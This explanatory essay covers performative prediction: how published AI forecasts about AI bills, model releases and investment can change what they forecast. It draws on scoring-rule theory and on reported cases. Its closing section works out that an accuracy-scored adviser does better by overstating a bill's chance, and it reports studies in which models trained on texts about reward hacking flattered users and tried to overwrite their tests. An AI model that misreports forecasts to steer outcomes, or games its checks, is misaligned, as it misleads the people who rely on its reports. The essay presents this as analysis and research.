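# When AI forecasts of AI progress and policy change their own outcomes

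## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A performative forecast changes the probability of the event it is about. Publishing a weather forecast does not change the chance of rain, but forecasts of elections, prices, epidemics and laws sometimes affect the outcome because the people whose choices settle it can read the forecast first. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance performs an act instead of describing one, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. An AI system that publishes forecasts about AI laws, investment or model releases may shift the decisions it is forecasting. If it does, its accuracy reflects its influence on those decisions as well as its ability to predict them.

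The following example is invented, numbers included. A legislature will vote on an AI bill, and an AI adviser has to say how likely the bill is to pass. An AI adviser here means an AI system whose forecasts decision-makers read and whose record they judge it by. If nobody reads a forecast, the bill has a 55% chance. But some legislators want to end up on the winning side, so a published forecast moves votes. Once the adviser has published a probability p, the true chance of passage is

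f(p) = 0.49 + 0.3p.

The response function f maps the published forecast to the true probability of the event after publication. Each ten-point increase in the adviser's forecast raises the bill's chance by three points.

| Published forecast | True chance after publication | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49% | 49 points too low |
| 20% | 55% | 35 points too low |
| 55% | 65.5% | 10.5 points too low |
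| 70% | 70% | none |
| 90% | 76% | 14 points too high |

If an adviser knew the unread chance of 55% and published it, the forecast would be wrong, because publishing it would raise the bill's chance to 65.5%. If the adviser foresaw this and published 65.5% instead, the chance would be 68.65%. Each correction leaves three tenths of the previous error, so the forecasts converge on 70%. Solving p = 0.49 + 0.3p gives the same answer directly, since p = 0.49/0.7 = 0.7. A forecast with f(p) = p is a fixed point, which is still correct after publication.

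The forecast of 70% is also self-fulfilling, because publishing it makes it true. If it had not been published, it would have been 15 points too high. The opposite is a self-defeating forecast, which becomes false because it is published. The usual example is a traffic app that predicts a road will be clear, which leads drivers to switch to that road and fill it up.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) introduced the term with a parable about a solvent bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to take their money out, and the withdrawals ruin it. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit no prediction can alter. His definition is narrower than later writers' because it requires the prophecy to be false at the start. He thought the pattern was so hard to correct because the prophet, though wrong at first, can cite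 what happened as proof of having been right all along. He mentioned the self-defeating case only in a footnote, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy".

Merton's main concern was racial prejudice. White unionists kept Black workers out of unions because they saw them as strikebreakers, and exclusion left many of those workers with little else but strikebreaking. The record of strikebreaking therefore fitted the unionists' belief. To show that exclusion was causing the strikebreaking, Merton pointed to industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers and where strikebreaking among them had virtually disappeared. He needed a case in which people had acted on a different belief to distinguish a true description from one that had made itself true.

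### When a public forecast can be correct

Twenty years before Merton, the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that economic forecasting could not work with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his argument that any forecast published with authority and reach would prompt economic activity that changed the outcome and so invalidated the forecast. The bill example shows that this argument goes too far. The adviser's influence would invalidate nearly every forecast the adviser could publish, but a forecast of 70% would still hold.

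Two 1954 papers made the general point that forecasts can change what they forecast. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), with prices in mind, distinguished private predictions, which have no effect, from public ones, which may, and asked when a public prediction could still be correct. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the trailing candidate (an underdog effect). All three researchers concluded that a correct public prediction exists whenever the response function is continuous.

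Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument with a pencil and a square. The horizontal axis shows the published forecast and the vertical axis shows the true probability, both from 0 to 1. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. The curve of f starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, because f(0) cannot be less than 0. It ends on the right edge, at or below the diagonal, because f(1) cannot be more than 1. Since f is continuous, the curve can be drawn without lifting the pencil, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere. In the bill example, the curve runs from 0.49 to 0.79 and crosses the diagonal at 0.7. For forecasts over more than two outcomes, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology.

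This is a weaker result than it may look. It says that a correct forecast exists, and a forecaster who does not know the response function may still have no way of finding it. There may also be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, return to the bank run, this time with a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability p of a run. They suppose that depositors respond so that the true probability is

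f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The subtracted product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so all three are fixed points. The middle one is a tipping point, because when the published forecast is on either side of 60%, the true chance ends up further from 60% than the forecast was. Publishing 50% brings the true chance to 47.6%, and publishing 70% brings it to 71.8%. A newspaper could print either 10% or 90% about the same bank on the same morning and be exactly right. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer one forecast to the other, even though the difference would matter greatly to depositors.

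The response function has exactly one fixed point if any change in the forecast changes the function's output by at most a constant fraction, less than one, of that change (Banach's fixed-point theorem). The bill example meets this condition with a factor of 0.3, which is also why the adviser's successive corrections converged.

Continuity can fail. In another invented example, the adviser has to forecast whether a company will release a certain AI model this year. A regulator reads the forecast and steps in only if it exceeds 50%. If the regulator steps in, the chance of release is 20%; otherwise it is 80%. No forecast can be correct, because any forecast above 50% makes the true chance 20%, and any other forecast makes it 80%. The adviser's smallest possible error is 30 points, from publishing exactly 50%.

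Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a Covid-19 version of this problem. A forecast of many infections leads to social distancing and so to few infections, while a forecast of few infections leads to no distancing and so to many. They note that this is sometimes called the prophet's dilemma. They propose a conditional forecast, which gives one probability for each action the policymakers could take. Boeken (2026), in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, works through a case almost identical to the regulator's, with a threshold of 25% instead of 20%.

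Real regulators are presumably less abrupt, and a more gradual response does formally restore a correct forecast. If the chance of release falls in a straight line from 80%, at a forecast of 45%, to 20%, at a forecast of 55%, the response function is continuous again and has a fixed point at exactly 50%. But an adviser that published 49% would face a true chance of 56%, so a one-point error in the forecast shifts the true chance by six points. If the adviser corrected itself step by step, as the one in the bill example did, its forecast would go from 49% to 56%, then alternate between 20% and 80% for ever. The 1954 papers settled whether a correct forecast exists, but not whether a forecaster could arrive at it.

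A correct public prediction does not even exist in as many cases as those papers suggested. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) took up Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole economy trading under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

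### What a scoring rule assumes

A scoring rule turns forecasts and outcomes into a number for judging the forecaster. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) defines a rule as strictly proper if every other report does worse. The computer scientist John McCarthy had worked on designing such rules in a 1956 paper, and he later described the problem in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik (McCarthy, 1981). In his example, someone pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed, and has to choose a payment rule that makes him state his real probabilities.

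The Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950, is the most familiar such rule for yes-or-no events. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Used this way it is a loss, so lower is better. (Some authors put a minus sign in front and call it a reward.)

Take the AI bill, and suppose that nobody reads the forecast, so that the chance stays at 55%. If the adviser reports 55%, it loses 0.45² = 0.2025 when the bill passes and 0.55² = 0.3025 when it fails. Its expected loss is

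0.55 × 0.2025 + 0.45 × 0.3025 = 0.2475.

If it reports 70% instead, the expected loss is 0.55 × 0.09 + 0.45 × 0.49 = 0.27. Reporting 40% also costs 0.27. Honesty is the cheapest policy, and a little algebra shows why this holds for any event. When the true probability is q and the report is p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second term is the penalty for misreporting, which the forecaster can reduce to zero by reporting p = q. The first term measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest at q = 50% and zero when the event is certain or impossible. The forecaster can't change this term, so honest forecasts of a coin toss and a near-certainty will get very different scores.

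Neither can do anything about it as long as q does not depend on p. Boeken and colleagues observe that most work on scoring rules assumes this, and that McCarthy's 1956 paper is one of the few to state the assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event. The assumption is obviously reasonable for weather forecasts, and it also holds for a sealed forecast, which nobody reads until the event is over. It fails for a published forecast of the AI bill, because q is now f(p) and changing the report changes both terms at once. The forecaster can then lower its expected loss either by reporting q truthfully or by using its report to change q.

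### Stable and score-maximising forecasts

Machine learning researchers took up this problem late. The field's standard theory assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the source of the data. Juan Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2020, in the paper that named performative prediction. In their framework, a developer deploys a predictive model and the population responds, so the data that arrive afterwards depend on which model the developer chose. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a bank whose model predicts that certain customers are likely to default. The bank charges them higher interest, which makes them more likely to default. The bank can retrain the model on the new data, but deploying the retrained model changes the data again.

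Perdomo and colleagues defined two properties that one might want in a model that affects the outcomes it predicts. A model is stable if, on the data its deployment produced, no other model would have done better. A model is performatively optimal if it does at least as well on the data it produces as any other model would do on the data that other model would produce. Only the second definition accounts for how the outcomes would change if a different model were deployed.

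Both ideas carry over to a single probability forecast. A forecast is stable if it remains the best one when the outcomes it produced are held fixed. Under a strictly proper score, the best report for an event of probability f(p) is f(p), so stable forecasts are fixed points, where p = f(p), as Oesterheld and colleagues show. In the bill example, the stable forecast is 70%. The score-maximising report, which the literature calls performatively optimal, has the best expected score once its effect on the event is counted. In the bill example this is 85%, although the bill would then have only a 74.5% chance.

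In the 1954 papers, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the argument, the forecast is a number that determines the outcome, another number, with no chance involved. A forecast that matches the outcome it causes, called a fixed point, then has zero error, so no other forecast can do better. But if a bill passes with probability 70%, even a perfectly correct forecast has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and a forecaster with influence over the vote may be able to lower that loss by reporting a different probability.

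Stability is also easier for an outsider to verify than optimality. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simple test for stability: collect data under present conditions, find the model that fits them best, and check whether the deployed model fits as well. For a forecaster with many similar questions, this amounts to checking whether events to which it gave 70% happened about 70% of the time. No such test exists for optimality, because it depends on what would have happened after forecasts that nobody published.

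## How a forecast about AI can move a release, an investment or a vote

The bill example rests on an assumption that ten extra points in the forecast add three points to the bill's chance of passing. To estimate that figure for a real forecast, a researcher would have to find out who reads it, what they do differently as a result, and whether that changes the outcome. For forecasts about AI, there is less evidence for each successive step. We can call a step documented if there is a real case on record, experimental if researchers have produced the effect under controlled conditions (usually with a stand-in for the real decision), and conjectural if it rests on reasoning about what people would probably do.

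### How good AI forecasters are, and who reads them

Few people would act on forecasts from a system with a poor record, but AI systems have recently become good at forecasting. Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events for points, runs a contest called the Metaculus Cup each season. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. One of the questions was whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development, so AI systems already compete at forecasting AI policy.

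Metaculus's own users had not expected a bot to win that cup. They put the chance at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's July blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Still, one contest involves a good deal of luck. The humans who enter are not necessarily the best in the world, and a four-month contest can't test forecasts over several years.

A stricter comparison slightly favoured humans. In spring 2026, Metaculus had ten professional forecasters answer 99 questions that bots were also answering, and hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It compared the professionals' pooled forecasts with those of a team of leading bots, on a scale where zero means a tie. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had averaged −20.03. The professionals had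 a clearer lead individually, with nine of the ten beating every bot.

The strongest claim for AI forecasters is based on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the claim for this reason. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in disputing the claim, but the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats and plans a new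 round with superforecasters this autumn.

Dominus (2026) raises a different problem in *The Copier Line*. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and entrants are given the current market price. Of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, none beat that price after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. An entrant could therefore do well on these questions by copying the market price and adding very little.

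AI forecasters also seem to be weakest on AI itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. This summer, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that within the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. Some experts see no special failure in this, because questions about AI progress are closely correlated, so one underestimate can look like many. Either way, people who trust an AI adviser for its forecasts of elections and oil prices may trust its forecasts about AI more than its record on AI supports.

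Forecasts made by AI already have buyers. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Mantic, a British startup, supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its sector and has worked for the British government. Other forecasts are public, such as those in Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which lists probabilities and reasoning from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside probabilities from experts and the Metaculus crowd.

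Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks people may take a precise probability, such as 11%, more seriously from an AI than from a person. He also points out that, unlike a human expert, an AI forecaster is a branded product that everyone can consult at once. This shared use could matter more for its influence than its accuracy does. If a thousand investors ask different advisers, many of the advisers' errors will cancel out, but if they all ask the same one, its error pushes all of them in the same direction.

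None of this shows that the buyers act on the forecasts. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, suggests that producing accurate forecasts may now be easier than working out how to use them in decisions.

### Releases

A few executives decide when a model comes out, and they can read any public forecast of the date. Forecasts might affect their decision in two ways, though both are conjectural. A confident forecast of an October release might lead customers and investors to expect one, which would make a delay more embarrassing and so less likely. Or, if executives read that a rival will probably launch in November, they may bring their own launch forward to October, and the rival may then hurry too.

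In the clearest recent case of a reversed release decision, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before it was due. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* attributes the decision to internal tests, which found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A handful of people could therefore reverse a release decision within weeks of the date, which is one condition for a forecast to have influence. But they acted on private information about the model, and neither account mentions any outside prediction.

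Anthropic's safety policy gives forecasts a more definite way to affect the company's decisions, because it makes some of its precautions depend on competitors. Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Under an escape clause, quoted by Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards in response to a rival that "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Judging whether a rival is on track to pass a threshold soon requires a forecast.

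Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic keeps some safeguards whatever its competitors do, but Williams and Freund explain that it will adopt stronger ones only if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. Forecasts could affect that decision too, because how clear a lead is depends partly on how soon others will catch up. Suppose an AI adviser publishes a forecast that a competitor has an 80% chance of matching Anthropic's best model within three months. If Anthropic believes it, the lead no longer looks clear, and Anthropic has less reason to hold back its next model. When that model comes out, the competitor works faster to match it. The forecast has then helped cause the close race it predicted. A forecast of 10% might have had the opposite effect, by persuading Anthropic that it had time to wait.

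The policy's wording is documented, but it is conjecture that Anthropic has ever relied on someone else's published forecast in this way. The policy also leaves the company plenty of room to ignore one. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, stresses that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, though he accepts that it had let people think it was binding itself. Anthropic (2023) has kept a public log of changes since the policy's first version, and in April 2026 it added there that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate.

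At least one executive is documented to have changed an outcome because people were betting on it. On 30 October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call about the company's quarterly results by reading out the words Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3. People had bet about $84,000 on whether anyone would say these words on the call, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). Tangermann's *Coinbase CEO Pulls Up Predictions Market During Earnings Call* quotes Armstrong telling listeners that he had been "tracking the prediction market". DeFi Rate's *Coinbase CEO Says Earnings-Call Stunt Was ‘Fun’ After Triggering Prediction Markets* reports that $80,933 of the bets were on the exchange Kalshi and about $4,000 were on its competitor Polymarket.

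This is weaker evidence for performative forecasts than it first appears. As far as anyone can tell, Armstrong would have read out the words whether the market put them at 20% or 90%. The response function would then be flat, with f(p) = 1 for every p, because the market changed the outcome by existing, regardless of the probability it displayed. Armstrong also gave up nothing by saying five words, whereas a company could lose a great deal by moving the release of a major AI model.

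### Knowing an outcome and causing it

OpenAI dismissed an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to an internal message that WIRED obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces. OpenAI told its staff somewhat before WIRED reported the dismissal in February 2026. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that prediction markets have courted people with inside information, on the grounds that their bets make prices more informative.

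An employee who learns of a launch date and bets on it moves the market price towards the truth without changing the date. If the employee could also set the date, the bet would give them a reason to change it. OpenAI has not disclosed the trades or the employee's job, so outsiders cannot rule out that this happened. But OpenAI described a misuse of information and did not allege that the employee had altered any decision.

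When insiders bet on an event they know is coming, the price rises before the event, just as it would if the price had caused the event. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that the analytics firm Unusual Whales found 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, all on events at OpenAI. In one episode, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. Determining whether a price caused an event requires knowing what would have happened without the forecast, which is why some people propose withholding some forecasts from their readers.

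Most reported cases seem to involve people who had inside information. ABC News' *Survival is at stake* (2026) reports that US prosecutors charged a Google employee in May 2026 with making more than $1 million on Polymarket by using inside information about what people were searching for. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that figure in the first three months of 2026. But it has also suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races, where they had some control over the result because they could at least lose on purpose.

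### Investment

Forecasts can also influence where money goes. If investors read that AI systems will soon be able to do far more, they may put more money into AI companies. The companies can then buy more chips and hire more researchers, so their systems improve sooner than they otherwise would. Forecasts of investment are even more likely to affect their own outcomes, because the people who read them also make the investments.

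AI forecasters have already affected prices. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane told Hürriyet Daily News that AI forecasting is "probably already having a small impact" on financial markets, because customers use it when deciding on trades. A founder has a motive to believe this, but the step from forecast to trade is direct. The effect is easier to see on prediction markets. One of Preseen's founders used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. He told Alexander that he could not repeat this because his AI had already taken the easy money, meaning that its bets had corrected the wrong prices.

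A change in a prediction market's price does not necessarily change the probability of the event. If an AI buys heavily in a market on the AI bill and the odds rise from 55% to 65%, the bill's actual chance of passing changes only if legislators, or people with influence over them, respond to the new odds. Investing in a chip factory or a new AI company is different, because the money itself helps produce the result.

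Moore's law is the usual example of a forecast that guided investment. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps based on this expectation, setting out what each coming generation of chips would require and when. Making a new generation takes many machines and materials from separate suppliers, all ready at about the same time. A supplier would hesitate to spend years on a tool that its customers might not need for a decade, and the roadmap gave everyone a common date to work towards. Moore later described his law as more or less self-fulfilling, since every company knew that it would fall behind its competitors if it progressed more slowly than the law predicted.

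Alternatively, Moore may have noticed a trend that had other causes. Smaller components were cheaper and faster, and customers kept paying for them, so manufacturers had good reason to keep shrinking them regardless of any forecast. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) studied 62 technologies, including chemicals and energy technologies, and found that steady exponential falls in cost were common. Most of those industries had no famous forecast to meet, so an exponential trend is poor evidence that a forecast was driving it.

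The roadmaps are better evidence because they document that companies planned around the forecast. It is much harder to say how much this sped up progress, since there was no chip industry without a roadmap for comparison. The effect of belief was also limited, since progress slowed when shrinking components became difficult and expensive, even though everyone in the industry knew Moore's law by then.

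AI has a pattern similar to Moore's law. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a language model's prediction error falls predictably as its developers increase its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. A company could use this pattern to estimate how much better a larger model would be before paying for it, which makes a very large training run easier to justify. Publishing the pattern does not change the error to expect from a given amount of computing power. But a forecast that someone will train a model with a hundred times more computing power by 2028 could help make itself true, because the outcome depends on what companies spend, and they may spend more if they believe the forecast.

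*Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in 2024 by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that AI as capable as human experts was plausible by 2027. Aschenbrenner then started an investment fund with the same name. The forecast therefore directed at least his own and his backers' money, but this doesn't show that the money brought the forecast closer to coming true. Companies whose AI products were selling well would have had a reason to expand without any essay.

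*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025), is the example people raise most often. It is a detailed scenario in which an American company automates its own AI research, a Chinese competitor follows close behind, and AI systems far exceed human abilities by the end of 2027. JD Vance, the US vice-president, said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. Critics worry that the scenario could help cause the race it describes. An official who believes China is months behind has a reason to speed up American projects, and an investor who believes the winner will be decided by 2027 has a reason to invest now.

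But the scenario was written partly as a warning, and it includes a second ending in which the United States slows down. Readers who took the warning seriously might support restrictions that would keep the main scenario from happening. The scenario may also have changed very little, because AI companies were openly trying to automate their own research before it appeared. There is evidence of who read it, but whether it raised spending, lowered it or had no effect is conjecture.

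Forecasts might move charitable money more easily than commercial money. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that politicians are hard to convince with forecasts, but that many people who fund and work on AI safety already take them seriously. Good automated forecasts about AI could therefore soon affect which projects get grants. Alexander's own experience suggests otherwise. His movement had recently put much of its money and energy into a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. When he asked two AI forecasters how likely such a treaty was, FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%.

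If its donors had believed those numbers and moved their money elsewhere, the treaty would have become even less likely, and the low forecasts would have been partly self-fulfilling. Alexander admitted to an "uh oh" moment but carried on, reasoning that such an unusual question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at. He is only one reader, but he is very sympathetic to forecasting, and the forecast still did not change his mind.

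### Voters and legislators

Researchers can run experiments on voters much more easily than on legislators, so most of the experimental evidence concerns elections. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) studied forecasts that give a candidate's chance of winning. Such forecasts look much more decisive than polls. If a candidate is forecast to win 52% of the vote, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of two points, the chance of winning is about 84%. A reader who mistakes 84% for a share of the vote will expect a landslide.

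Westwood and colleagues tested how Americans respond to election forecasts. In a survey experiment about a hypothetical race, they varied whether people saw each candidate's expected share of the vote or chance of winning. Seeing the chance of winning made people more certain of the result and confused many of them. In another experiment, participants played a game in which they paid to vote and earned money if their side won. They voted less when a forecast made the result look settled. The researchers also examined survey data from the 2016 presidential election, for which prominent final forecasts had put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at about 71% to more than 99%. People who expected a decisive result were less likely to report having voted.

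If the leading candidate's supporters are the most likely to stay at home, a confident forecast that the candidate will win makes that win less likely. In the bill example, by contrast, a higher forecast attracts votes. Experiments provide evidence that forecasts affect people's willingness to vote. The link to turnout in 2016 is only a correlation, which could arise if people who had already lost interest in the campaign both assumed it was over and didn't bother to vote. Nobody has established that forecasts changed the result.

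Legislators may well respond differently. Most of them vote anyway, and everyone can see how they voted, so the main reason that confident forecasts discourage voters hardly applies. Siding with the winner may also earn them the goodwill of party leaders or a change to the text in exchange for their support. This could produce the bandwagon that the bill example assumes. But party managers count likely votes before an important division and talk to members privately, so a legislature's leaders often know more about the result than any outside forecaster and may learn very little from an adviser's 70%.

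A forecast might have more effect before the vote. Leaders often avoid bringing a bill to a vote they expect to lose, so a low forecast could help keep the bill off the agenda. Companies affected by the bill may respond too. Mantic already has a client that buys scenarios about future regulation. If such a company read that the AI bill had a 70% chance of passing, it might decide that the bill can't be stopped and negotiate for better terms, which would weaken the opposition and help the bill pass. Or it might pay for a campaign against the bill. Both responses are conjecture, and they push the outcome in opposite directions, so it is risky to assume even the sign of the slope for a real legislature, let alone its size.

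### Warnings that prompt a law

Warnings are meant to be self-defeating, at least when someone can still prevent the harm. Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives examples from climate change, natural disasters, pandemics and new technologies.

The AI bill can illustrate this, with some more invented numbers. Suppose that the chance of a serious AI accident over the next ten years is 30% if the bill fails and 10% if it passes. With the bill's chance at 55%, the overall chance of an accident is

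0.45 × 30% + 0.55 × 10% = 19%.

Now the adviser publishes a warning that puts the risk at 30%. It alarms legislators, and the bill's chance rises to 85%. The chance of an accident falls to

0.15 × 30% + 0.85 × 10% = 13%.

The warning was exactly right about the risk without the law, but 17 points too high once the law passed. If the accident never happens, critics will call the warning a false alarm, and the adviser's record will look worse because its readers acted on the warning.

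An adviser could try to allow for this by also forecasting the legislators' response and publishing a lower number. Unfolding Atlas argues that climate scientists face this dilemma. If their public predictions assumed that governments would act, the predictions would be less alarming, and governments might then not act. The essay recommends conditional forecasts, as Boeken and colleagues did for Covid-19. Many readers probably already take a dire prediction to mean "this will happen unless we do something".

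Warnings almost certainly lead to laws sometimes. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the probability in the warning, because a warning also contains arguments, examples and often the name of somebody important.

### Persuasion and bare probabilities

The same difficulty affects the best evidence that AI systems can change people's minds. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations make this stronger evidence than self-reported beliefs alone.

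But those systems were trying to persuade. An AI adviser that publishes "70%" offers no argument, and we can't infer from the study how far that number alone would move anyone. The participants also weren't legislators, who have constituents to answer to and staff to brief them on the other side of the argument.

Real AI advisers fall in between, because they usually publish reasons with their probabilities. FutureSearch's answer to one of Alexander's questions, about halving the rate of colds by 2040, came with a four-point explanation and 212 sources. Hindustan Times notes that being able to explain a forecast helps persuade decision-makers to take it seriously. An adviser could therefore influence its readers through the choice and wording of its reasons even when it reports its probability honestly. An experiment could test this by showing some readers only the probability and others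 the probability with its explanation, then comparing their decisions. For the AI bill, the experiment would be more useful if the participants had a vote on it.

### Forecasts as training text

A forecast about AI can also affect AI systems even if no one believes it. Developers train language models on public text, which includes many predictions that AI will deceive people or escape control. If a model learns from these predictions how AI systems behave, it may become more likely to behave that way itself. The forecast would then be self-fulfilling, in roughly Merton's sense.

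Berglund and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the basic mechanism in *Taken out of context*, using harmless examples to show that a model can learn a behaviour from descriptions alone. They trained models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, such as one that always answers in German, but not on any of the chatbots' answers. When later prompted to respond as one of those chatbots, a model could sometimes act as described.

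In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a prediction of misbehaviour. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a trick instead of doing the task. They trained models on generated documents that described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking but didn't demonstrate how to do it. The models became more inclined to flatter users and reason deceptively, and occasionally tried to overwrite the code testing them. Further training of the kind companies normally do before releasing a model removed the most serious behaviour.

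Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea at an earlier stage of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and varied how much of the training text discussed AI systems behaving badly or well. Extra documents about bad behaviour made the models choose bad actions more often, while extra documents about good behaviour reduced the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects without removing them.

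These experiments provide more direct evidence than anything available for releases or legislation, because the researchers controlled what the models read and compared the results. But they used large numbers of documents written for the experiments, and none tested whether ordinary published forecasts have any effect. A page stating that AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster is a much weaker description of how a model should behave than thousands of stories in which AI systems lie.

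## Why accuracy scores reward influence

Suppose that legislators respond to the adviser as in the bill example, so that each ten-point increase in its forecast raises the bill's chance of passing by three points. Its operators judge it by its Brier score, and it publishes whichever forecast has the lowest expected loss, calculated using the correct response function. It has no preference about whether the bill passes. We can work out what it will publish from these assumptions.

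### The best report on the bill

If the adviser reports p, the bill passes with probability f(p), which costs the adviser (1 − p)², and fails with probability 1 − f(p), which costs it p². The expected loss is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = f(p) − 2p·f(p) + p².

Substituting f(p) = 0.49 + 0.3p gives

0.49 − 0.68p + 0.4p².

This is a parabola that opens upwards, so its lowest point is at p = 0.85, where its slope, −0.68 + 0.8p, equals zero.

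| Report | True chance after publication | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 65.5% | 0.237 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.201 |
| 100% | 79% | 0.210 |

The only correct forecast is 70%, but the adviser scores better with 85%. Overstating the chance by 10.5 points adds 0.011 to its penalty, but also makes the vote more predictable, which subtracts 0.020. A forecast of 100% is 21 points too high and scores the same as the correct forecast.

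The gain from misreporting is only 0.009, about 4% of the honest loss, and nobody could detect it from one vote, where the adviser's actual loss will be either 0.0225 or 0.7225. Most of the adviser's influence also comes from publishing at all. An honest 70% already lifts the bill's chance from 55% to 70%, and the misreport adds another 4.5 points. But those 4.5 points have nothing to do with the bill's merits or with informing anybody. (Whether a real system would find the better report depends on how its developers train it. Here the adviser simply knows it.)

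### A stake in the outcome

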